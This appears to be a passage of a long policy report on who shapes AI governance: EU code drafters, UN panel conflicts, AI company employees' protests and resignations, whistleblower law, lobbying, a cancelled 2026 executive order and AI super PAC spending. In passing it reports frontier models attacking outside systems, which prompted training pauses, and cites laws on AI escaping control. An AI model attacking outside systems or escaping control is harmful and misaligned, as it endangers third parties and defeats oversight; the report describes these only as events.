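Researchers had much more control in Brussels. The EU AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose AI models and leaves the detail to a code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the act. In September 2024 the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models, appointed independent experts to lead four working groups. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Bommasani was a vice-chair of the group on transparency and copyright. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote three drafts, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments could comment on them.

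The rule on outside testing shows what these experts could achieve. The preamble to the act allows the required evaluations to be internal or external. The drafters went further:

- **November 2024, first draft.** Developers would let independent experts assess risks and safeguards, both before and after release.
- **March 2025, third draft.** Developers would have to obtain an outside assessment of the risks before release, including tests of the model, unless the model counted as sufficiently safe.
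- **July 2025, final text.** Qualified outside evaluators have to test the model. A developer is exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment. It is also excused if it searches early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and cannot appoint any. It then has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

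The final text is narrower than the third draft. Outsiders test the model, but the company judges what the results mean for the overall risk. The second exemption could also become important, since few organisations can test frontier models for dangerous abilities.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, had attacked the third draft's outside assessments as burdensome. The association may well have helped narrow the clause, although the published drafts don't show who was behind each change. Model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants did not. The US government objected to the code in an April 2025 letter to the Commission, but no public evidence connects the letter to this clause.

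Even so, outside testing survived as the default, although the act had left it optional and the industry opposed it. Campaign groups wanted it too, so the researchers cannot take all the credit. But unlike the members of the American consortium, the researchers could put the clause into the first draft, so the companies had to argue for removing it.

### Conflicts of interest

Giving researchers this much influence makes their other interests matter more. *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported on 25 September that the UN panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. As a safeguard, the UN assessed candidates' declarations of interest before nominating them and, where necessary, agreed on remedies such as having a member withdraw from a discussion,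 according to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026).

Outsiders cannot easily check whether those safeguards work. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel named its funders (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but did not say how much each gave or on what conditions. The panel's report also left out members' declarations. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. They ask the panel to publish the declarations and the amounts, and to set up a standing committee on conflicts of interest with rules on when members must withdraw. They also want states to pay into a common pool, so that no single government's money supports a particular report.

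Under the IPCC's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024), a conflict exists when an individual could make a direct and material gain from the outcome of a report. Sincerely holding a strong view does not count, though the organisers should balance such views when they choose authors. By that standard, Bengio's fear of advanced AI is a bias to balance, and a donor's investment in Anthropic would be a conflict only if a panel member also stood to gain. The clearest possible conflicts involve the four members who, according to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

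Bengio's many appointments raise a different problem. In 2025 the British government announced a £720,000 no-bid contract for Mila, the institute Bengio founded, to support work on the International AI Safety Report. Bengio also joined the advisory board of a British research programme that later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, which Bengio also founded, for a project that Bengio leads. The government told the House of Lords that the board has no role in choosing grants, but did not answer a question about declarations and withdrawals. Kahl complains that each institution checks its own decision and may not consider how the roles affect one another, but makes no allegation against Bengio.

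A ban on industry ties would settle some of these cases. The EU's scientific panel, which advises on enforcing the AI Act, excludes anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties warns in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* that companies could overturn decisions in court if that panel were not objectively impartial. It also argues that AI providers have spent years funding think tanks and academics, whom a ban on employees would not necessarily exclude. But a very strict rule would leave few panel members who have seen how a company builds a frontier model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offers a sensible compromise. It would keep people with direct ties to industry or government off the main committee but allow up to three experts with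 industry ties in each working group.

### Who gave the experts a mandate?

Technical experts can also be honest and well informed but have no right to decide for everyone else. At the UN, the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace said that AI governance "is not a matter for the UN to dictate". This objection is weak against the UN panel, which cannot dictate anything. The panel's defenders add that it has a better mandate than the alternatives. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* contrasts a panel founded by all UN member states with the 2026 G7 summit, where heads of state met technology executives while most of the world took no part.

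Some critics think the panel is too timid. The Manushya Foundation, a human rights group, mocks its preliminary report as a "citation collage" and argues that nobody can be politically neutral about a technology that a handful of billionaires own. Even a neutral report sets priorities, and Tucker and colleagues note that the panel gave more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the everyday harms of existing systems, as its most prominent members do in their research, and did not explain how it chose those priorities.

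Governments could supervise the experts more closely, as they do in climate science, where they approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. That gives the summary political weight but lets governments bargain over the wording. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to have some administrative role in the AI panel. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The panel ended up independent, with a vague founding resolution, and had to write its own rules.

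The objection is much stronger against the drafters of the EU code, because their choices affect what companies have to do. Elected legislators had authorised a code in the AI Act, but some of them thought the drafters had gone beyond their instructions. The first draft required developers to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third only listed it as a risk they could consider. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the act protested to the Commission that narrowing an agreed law like this was undemocratic. The final code makes developers consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further dangers, but it requires them to assess only four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

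## Researchers inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies can object while their company is still deciding whether to sign a contract or release a model, whereas the experts who drafted the EU code had to bargain with the companies from outside. Employees have objected repeatedly since 2018, with mixed results. In 2023, OpenAI's staff used their leverage to defeat the board that was supposed to oversee the company.

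### Why companies listen and why staff keep quiet

Staff with scarce skills have leverage partly because rival companies compete to hire them. Amodei says job applicants can use this competition too. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but worries that some candidates name a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what recruits want.

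Staff also have inside knowledge, but much of their pay comes as shares, which lose value if a warning hurts the company. Confidentiality agreements stop them from revealing what they know, and non-disparagement agreements stop them from criticising the company at all, sometimes for life. Researchers whose skills are in demand can credibly threaten to leave, but if they do, they lose their say in the decision, and the company can hire someone with fewer objections.

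Some pressures are less formal. In video statements for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers said that the companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* also reports that Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had found the company's teams increasingly cut off from one another and its direction harder to influence.

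### Project Maven and Google's return to defence work

In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. About a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and published a set of AI Principles, in which it promised not to develop technology designed to cause harm, or surveillance that violated international norms, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. The staff had won a decision on one contract and a general policy, but the Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors.

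The principles always allowed some military work. In 2021 Google and Amazon signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. According to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), the contract barred the companies from shutting down the service or denying it to particular government bodies. In 2022 Google won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. When employees held sit-ins against Nimbus in April 2024, Google fired about 50 people.

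In February 2025 Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, less than seven years after making them. The company did not need anyone's permission to remove them.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders had put a nonprofit board in charge so that it could overrule commercial interests. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

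The staff had a financial reason to want Altman back, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employee shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. They may also have trusted him more than the directors, who had barely explained his dismissal. Their support for him was not simply a choice of profit over safety. A law firm's review later found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, although former director Helen Toner said that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes.

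The threat to leave was unusually strong because nearly everyone made it at once and one employer was ready to hire them all. The board kept its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but from then on its members knew that the staff might leave with him.

### The resignations of 2024 and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where they had led the team working on how to control AI much more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded the team and then formed a Safety and Security Committee, which VentureBeat reported included many of OpenAI's own directors. When OpenAI announced the committee, it also said it had begun training its next frontier model.

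Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left, risking nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. After press coverage, OpenAI released former employees from such agreements and said it would not take back their shares, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

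On 4 June Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, six of them anonymously. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked AI companies for four commitments:

- They would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding shares or other benefits that staff had already earned.
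- They would give current and former staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- They would let staff raise concerns in public too, provided they protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had created its committee and backed down over shares before the letter appeared, so the letter can't have caused either. The letter also didn't end such restrictions elsewhere. In October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had just left Google DeepMind, told the BBC that she was in principle barred from criticising Google for the rest of her life.

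### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed in early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation restricted the use of Claude by the military and its contractors, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

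Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist the same pressure. According to TechRadar, they accused the government of playing the companies off against each other and argued that this would fail once employees knew their counterparts' position. A joint letter made sense because a refusal by Google's staff would achieve little if OpenAI took the contract.

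In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, former researcher Alex Turner describes how he also tried private persuasion. He had lunch with Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, who had signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. He wrote a framework for military work, but nobody evaluated it, and he tried messaging the chief executive directly. Google later signed, although senior managers had insisted that it would not give in.

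On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google and OpenAI, to use AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google's contract allows any lawful government purpose. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I feel ashamed of my work"; 王, 2026), a Chinese account of the BBC's interviews, reports that the contract excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control" (translated). The clause covers the two uses that worried the letter's signatories, but it seems to permit both if the oversight is adequate. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from Google DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google appeared unable to veto what the Pentagon did with its AI.

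More resignations followed the contracts. A Google director left in June, saying management had "lost its moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*), and Liguori left in October. These departures did not undo the agreement, but Liguori spoke publicly despite her contract, and other DeepMind employees were seeking release from terms that kept them silent about AI's effects (Rochefort, 2026, *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*). By early November Google had reversed its position on gagging former staff, which Breese partly credits to Liguori.

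Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had relied on two legal powers. In August a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider reliance on Claude a national security risk. Anthropic said it was considering seeking further review. Any executive who now sides with staff against the Pentagon knows that the consequences may go well beyond losing a contract.

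### Resignations and delays in autumn 2026

Researchers had been leaving over safety all year. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in one week of February. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September attracted far more attention. Coxon, who had worked on training models at both companies, wrote that neither was acting responsibly and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

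Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of this account. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that employees worried more the more senior they were. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic had largely avoided such rebukes before. Within a week, Amodei made his first call for a slowdown. The resignation may have affected the timing, but OpenAI and Anthropic had both already paused some training after their models attacked outside systems. Nolan attributes those pauses partly to the same concerns that had led employees to sign "Pacing the Frontier". Both companies went on developing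 stronger models.

On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the strongest internal models could be safely released. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) was based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, several of whom feared that executives would put profit first. The sources are anonymous, and their accounts cannot show what share of either workforce agrees, but neither company denied the disagreement in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

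Six days later, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety-related projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule for frontier models, and take this as confirming some of the Axios reporting.

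Amodei confirmed the delays but did not say that staff had forced them. The Axios article can't have caused the training delay, because Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned a delay in that article. The internal debate could have caused it, but Amodei said the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. He denied that an incident was responsible, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he was prepared to postpone the training further.

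A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would use the time for the later stages, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that if the delay were fake, someone would blow the whistle. The transfer of 100 people makes a fake delay less likely, since it takes them off other work, but outsiders cannot check what those people are doing.

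### When staff pressure worked

The number of signatures only partly explains why employees succeeded in 2018, with thousands, and failed in 2026, with nearly a thousand from two companies. A better explanation is what a company stood to lose by meeting their demands. Google told its staff that Project Maven was worth only about $9 million, while a company that refused the Pentagon in 2026 risked the treatment that Anthropic had received. Competitors also mattered, because a Google researcher who objected to the Pentagon agreement could not avoid the issue by moving to OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon, which had all signed similar ones.

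Support from executives also seems to matter a great deal. Anthropic kept its limits on military use because its executives wanted them, and Amodei had argued for slowing down before he delayed the training. In such cases staff may strengthen a decision that their managers already favour. The clearest example of a workforce overruling the people in charge is from 2023, when OpenAI employees did so to restore a chief executive.

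Most of the other successes were narrow. Google dropped one contract, and Anthropic postponed one training run, which it can start in January without anyone's approval. Google's AI Principles did change company policy, but they were voluntary. Google abandoned their limits on weapons when it wanted to compete for defence work, and the staff who had won those limits had no way to enforce them.

Staff have had the most success in protecting their own freedom to speak. OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' shares, and Google backed away from restricting what former employees could say. Both changes apply to many people and cost the companies little money, though they could prove expensive if more insiders talk. Neither change gives staff more control over decisions about contracts or models.

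### What whistleblower law protects

American law generally protects private employees who report specific kinds of wrongdoing, but most AI dangers are not illegal, so employees who report them often lack protection. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has partly closed this gap since January 2026. It protects any employee of a frontier developer who reports a breach of the law itself, such as hiding a critical safety incident from the state. It also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents if they report a serious danger, even when nobody has broken a law.

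Some of the statute's provisions resemble the requests in the "Right to Warn" letter. According to the text on FindLaw, large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with their directors every quarter. If employees show that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The letter's signatories deserve at most part of the credit, since three campaign groups sponsored the bill and Anthropic supported it.

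The law has large gaps:

- **People.** Contractors have no protection, although companies often hire them to test models for dangers. An analysis for the California Assembly lists their removal among the changes made to the bill.
- **Harm.** A danger counts only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes that the AI commits without meaningful human oversight, or an AI that escapes control.
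- **Recipients.** Staff can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The law does not protect them if they go to a newspaper.
- **Penalty.** The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, against up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* considers this far too little to deter a large developer, though an employee can also sue for damages.

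SB 53 would have protected an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in only if they had reasonable grounds to expect damage on that scale, or evidence that OpenAI was breaking the law. The law would help even less with a military contract, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It does not cover Liguori, who worked in London. But if Anthropic's training delay were a sham, an employee could probably report it to the attorney general, because large developers may not make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

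Proving retaliation is also difficult. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company said her objections were unrelated to the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53's rule on proof would help in such a dispute only if the law covered the concerns, and it usually would not cover harm to children from a chatbot.

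Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report any "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that offers nearly the same protections and also covers contractors. Sayidali and colleagues think the amendment has the best chance of a vote, because Congress has to pass the defence bill. A separate House bill from October would protect current and former employees of companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). By early December Congress had enacted none of them.

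## Industry lobbying and direct access to leaders

Researchers who try to influence policy in Washington compete with thousands of paid lobbyists, most of whom work for companies. They also compete with a few investors and chief executives who can speak to the president directly.

### The scale of lobbying

For *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched federal lobbying records from 2020 to 2025 for mentions of AI, autonomous vehicles or data centres. They work for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants strict rules for AI. In 2025, 3,570 people lobbied on these subjects at least once. They made up 26% of all federal lobbyists, and their number had grown by 168% since 2022. Over the same period, the number of organisations that hired such lobbyists rose from 304 to 1,024.

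Many lobbyists have several clients, so Tanglis and O'Grady also counted each pairing of a lobbyist with a client. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the 6,110 pairings in 2025, and unions, universities and advocacy groups made up the rest. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce hired the most lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was among the top 30.

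In these figures, a Walmart lobbyist who mentioned AI once in a year counts as much as one who works on nothing else. Software companies hired less than a third of the corporate lobbyists, and many of the others worked for banks, hospitals or weapons makers. A filing names the subject but does not have to give the client's position, so the total includes people who want subsidies or clearer rules, and some who want stricter ones. The number of lobbyists can't establish Tanglis and O'Grady's claim that the surge "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI".

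The records also leave a lot out. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a search for particular phrases misses filings that refer to data centres as "energy infrastructure". It also misses the companies' work at the federal energy regulator, where much data centre policy is made outside the lobbying rules. Most importantly for AI policy, a chief executive who occasionally calls the president does not have to register as a lobbyist, because federal law generally exempts people who spend less than a fifth of their time for a client on lobbying.

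### How companies steer policy

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in early 2024, including congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most for AI in the United States. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 named advocacy such as private meetings and dinners, and 10 named academic capture, meaning influence over universities through funding, jobs and computing power.

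Some companies can set the agenda by telling officials that regulation would mean losing an arms race with China, or by confining the discussion to technical details. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, compared debating companies on those details to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military will always know better. Other companies publish their own safety policies early so that legislators will use them as a starting point.

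Some of these methods help companies compete directly with independent researchers for influence. Seven interviewees described the influence that comes with technical or social status. According to one, executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and promote "the builders", who supposedly understand AI too well to fear it. Companies can also support academics who already agree with them, for example by paying for a professorship. An official who consults one of these academics may hear an honest opinion that a company has helped to make prominent.

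Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as occurring only when industry has influenced a policy and the result is against the public interest. Most of their interviewees did not think American AI policy met this definition, although many worried about how much influence industry had. The sample was small and not random, and it excluded anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The counts therefore show which methods of influence informed outsiders noticed, but not how well those methods worked.

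Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, studied news coverage. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to develop a list of 27 patterns of capture, from lobbying and bribery to hyping technology. Pairs of coders then looked for these patterns in 100 articles. Twenty-five came from a collection of articles that researchers had shared because they concerned capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act. The coders found 249 instances of the patterns across 89 of the articles.

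Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had shared but in only 3% of the Reuters reports. The coders had trouble telling the patterns apart. Working separately, they chose exactly the same patterns for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion.

The list is also much broader than Wei and colleagues' definition, including breaches of copyright law and governments that repeat industry's arguments, whether or not any policy changed as a result. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the effect on regulation, so their results are more useful as a record of the arguments that accompany industry pressure. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles, and complaints about red tape in 15%. Appeals to the national interest were also frequent, and President Trump made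 one when he cancelled an executive order in May 2026.

### The cancelled order of May 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and gave it only to selected partners. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them about it. Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order on AI and cybersecurity.

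Under the leaked draft, developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 90 days before public release, so that officials and "trusted partners" could find and fix vulnerabilities. Taking part would be voluntary. The draft even said that nothing in the section authorised mandatory licensing, as Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reported. According to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated their support. The press accounts allow a fairly detailed reconstruction of what followed:

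- **Early in the week of 18 May.** David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March, attended official briefings and reportedly said he would not oppose the order. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters published a letter asking for mandatory tests.
- **Wednesday 20 May.** The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. That night Sacks began to object that a later government could make the voluntary review compulsory.
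- **Thursday 21 May.** Sacks telephoned Trump in the morning without telling White House staff. About three hours before the ceremony, with some of the executives already in the air, the White House called it off. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.
- **Tuesday 2 June.** Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony. It kept the review voluntary and shortened it to 30 days.

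The accounts agree on Sacks but conflict about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta. The Washington Post reported that both men had also called Trump and helped convince him. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* also reports that both spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Musk replied that this was false, that he still did not know what was in the order, and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after that decision, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Both men were developing rival models and had reason to deny influencing the decision, but the reports that contradict them rely on anonymous sources. Semafor describes a less direct route, in which Musk and others won over officials at the National Economic Council and in the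 vice president's office.

It is also unclear how much persuasion Trump needed. One of Axios' sources said the main reason for the delay was that he "just hates regulation". Departments were still arguing about who should run the tests, and some people in the industry wondered why the Treasury would lead the work on security flaws.

Reporters disagreed about who had won in June, too. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two versions of the order nearly identical, while Politico presents the shorter window as the industry's latest victory. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the 30-day window and with keeping the review voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* presents the order as a victory for Susie Wiles, the White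 House chief of staff, who revived the proposal with Bessent and the national cyber director despite Sacks's initial resistance.

Both descriptions are partly right. The government's review period fell from 90 days to 30, but companies had reportedly asked for 14. The cut may also be smaller than it looks. The draft counted its 90 days back from public release, while the Washington Times (2026) reports that the 30 days come before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which may happen well before public release.

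### Is it easier to block a rule than to pass one?

The events of 21 May seem to confirm that blocking a policy takes less influence than getting one adopted. The draft order had survived weeks of negotiation between departments and had the support of two leading developers. Public opinion was also favourable. In one poll, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government to test models before release, though the poll was by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules. Sacks no longer held his White House post, but he stopped the order with objections he had first raised the night before.

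But the president he called already disliked the order, and the same call might have failed with one who wanted it. The last-minute objection also blocked the order for only twelve days. Once Wiles and Bessent pressed for it again, its opponents had to bargain. They secured a shorter window but did not stop the order.

Trying to pass a law is a better test of the industry's influence. Many AI companies and investors want a federal law that overrides state AI rules. Senator Ted Cruz failed to get such a provision through Congress in 2025, a year when more than a quarter of federal lobbyists worked on AI. Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws, but an order is weaker than a statute. The difficulty of passing bills in Congress, which held up Senator Warner's testing bill in September 2026, therefore also protected state laws from the industry. This difficulty seems to favor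 whoever is defending existing law. At the federal level, that is usually the companies, because there are so few federal rules on AI.

Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, conclude that stable policy will have to come from Congress. They accept that the draft had drawbacks. A company that took part would release its models later than one that didn't, CAISI might lack the staff to test every model, and officials could favour some companies when choosing the trusted partners. They still think the draft was about as modest as a federal response could be. A statute would be harder to undo with a phone call, but also harder to pass, because opponents have many more chances to stop a bill in Congress than an order in the White House.

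Even with the order blocked, the government was intervening in access to AI models. Kahn notes that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, while OpenAI expanded access to a model of nearly equal ability without the same scrutiny. Without a general rule, officials were deciding case by case, which is presumably worse for a company in dispute with the administration, as Anthropic was.

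### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

Both sides also sought access through elections, a slower route. They used super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns if they do not coordinate with the candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

The larger network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried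 to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections, though such a gift may free other money for campaigning.

The networks' biggest contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future, which disliked the law, spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had similar views on AI and had also campaigned on AI safety. In an interview with The Intercept, Bores argued that the spending had made AI a more prominent issue.

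After that the networks mostly avoided close races, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a candidate in a competitive race was $4.8 million, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races also lost. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

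In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) attributes some Democratic victories to anger about data centres. But Democrats did well across the country, so a Republican's defeat is weak evidence of the effect of AI money. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Campaign money can still have effects that election results do not show. A donation to a candidate in a safe seat will not change who wins, but it may buy goodwill from someone who will soon vote on AI bills. Campaign spending may also frighten legislators. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees recalled that many elected officials took Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 promise to fund like-minded candidates as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. The $8.1 million spent against Bores probably frightened legislators too, although Public First showed that a legislator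 facing such spending could get help.

With the AI super PAC Leading the Future, voters could not always see who was paying. The group routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

### Who is capturing whom?

Opponents of regulation say the safety movement is the one capturing policy. They can cite the economist George Stigler, who argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and serves it. In his theory, established companies welcome strict rules, such as licences, that keep out new competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that legislators who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose the public to such capture, because the technology changes fast, companies know much more than regulators, and a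 few companies hold most of the resources. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that lawyers, teachers, media companies and other groups whose income AI threatens could also put pressure on a central AI regulator.

Critics have made the same charge against researchers and donors. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Critics said the fellows were drawing attention to extinction and away from present harms, to the benefit of leading companies with ties to the foundation. The safety side also has Anthropic's gifts and Public First's $15 million for Bores, so its influence no longer appears to rest only on professors' reputations.

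*Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge, which *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites, argues that companies use "AI safety" to resist oversight.

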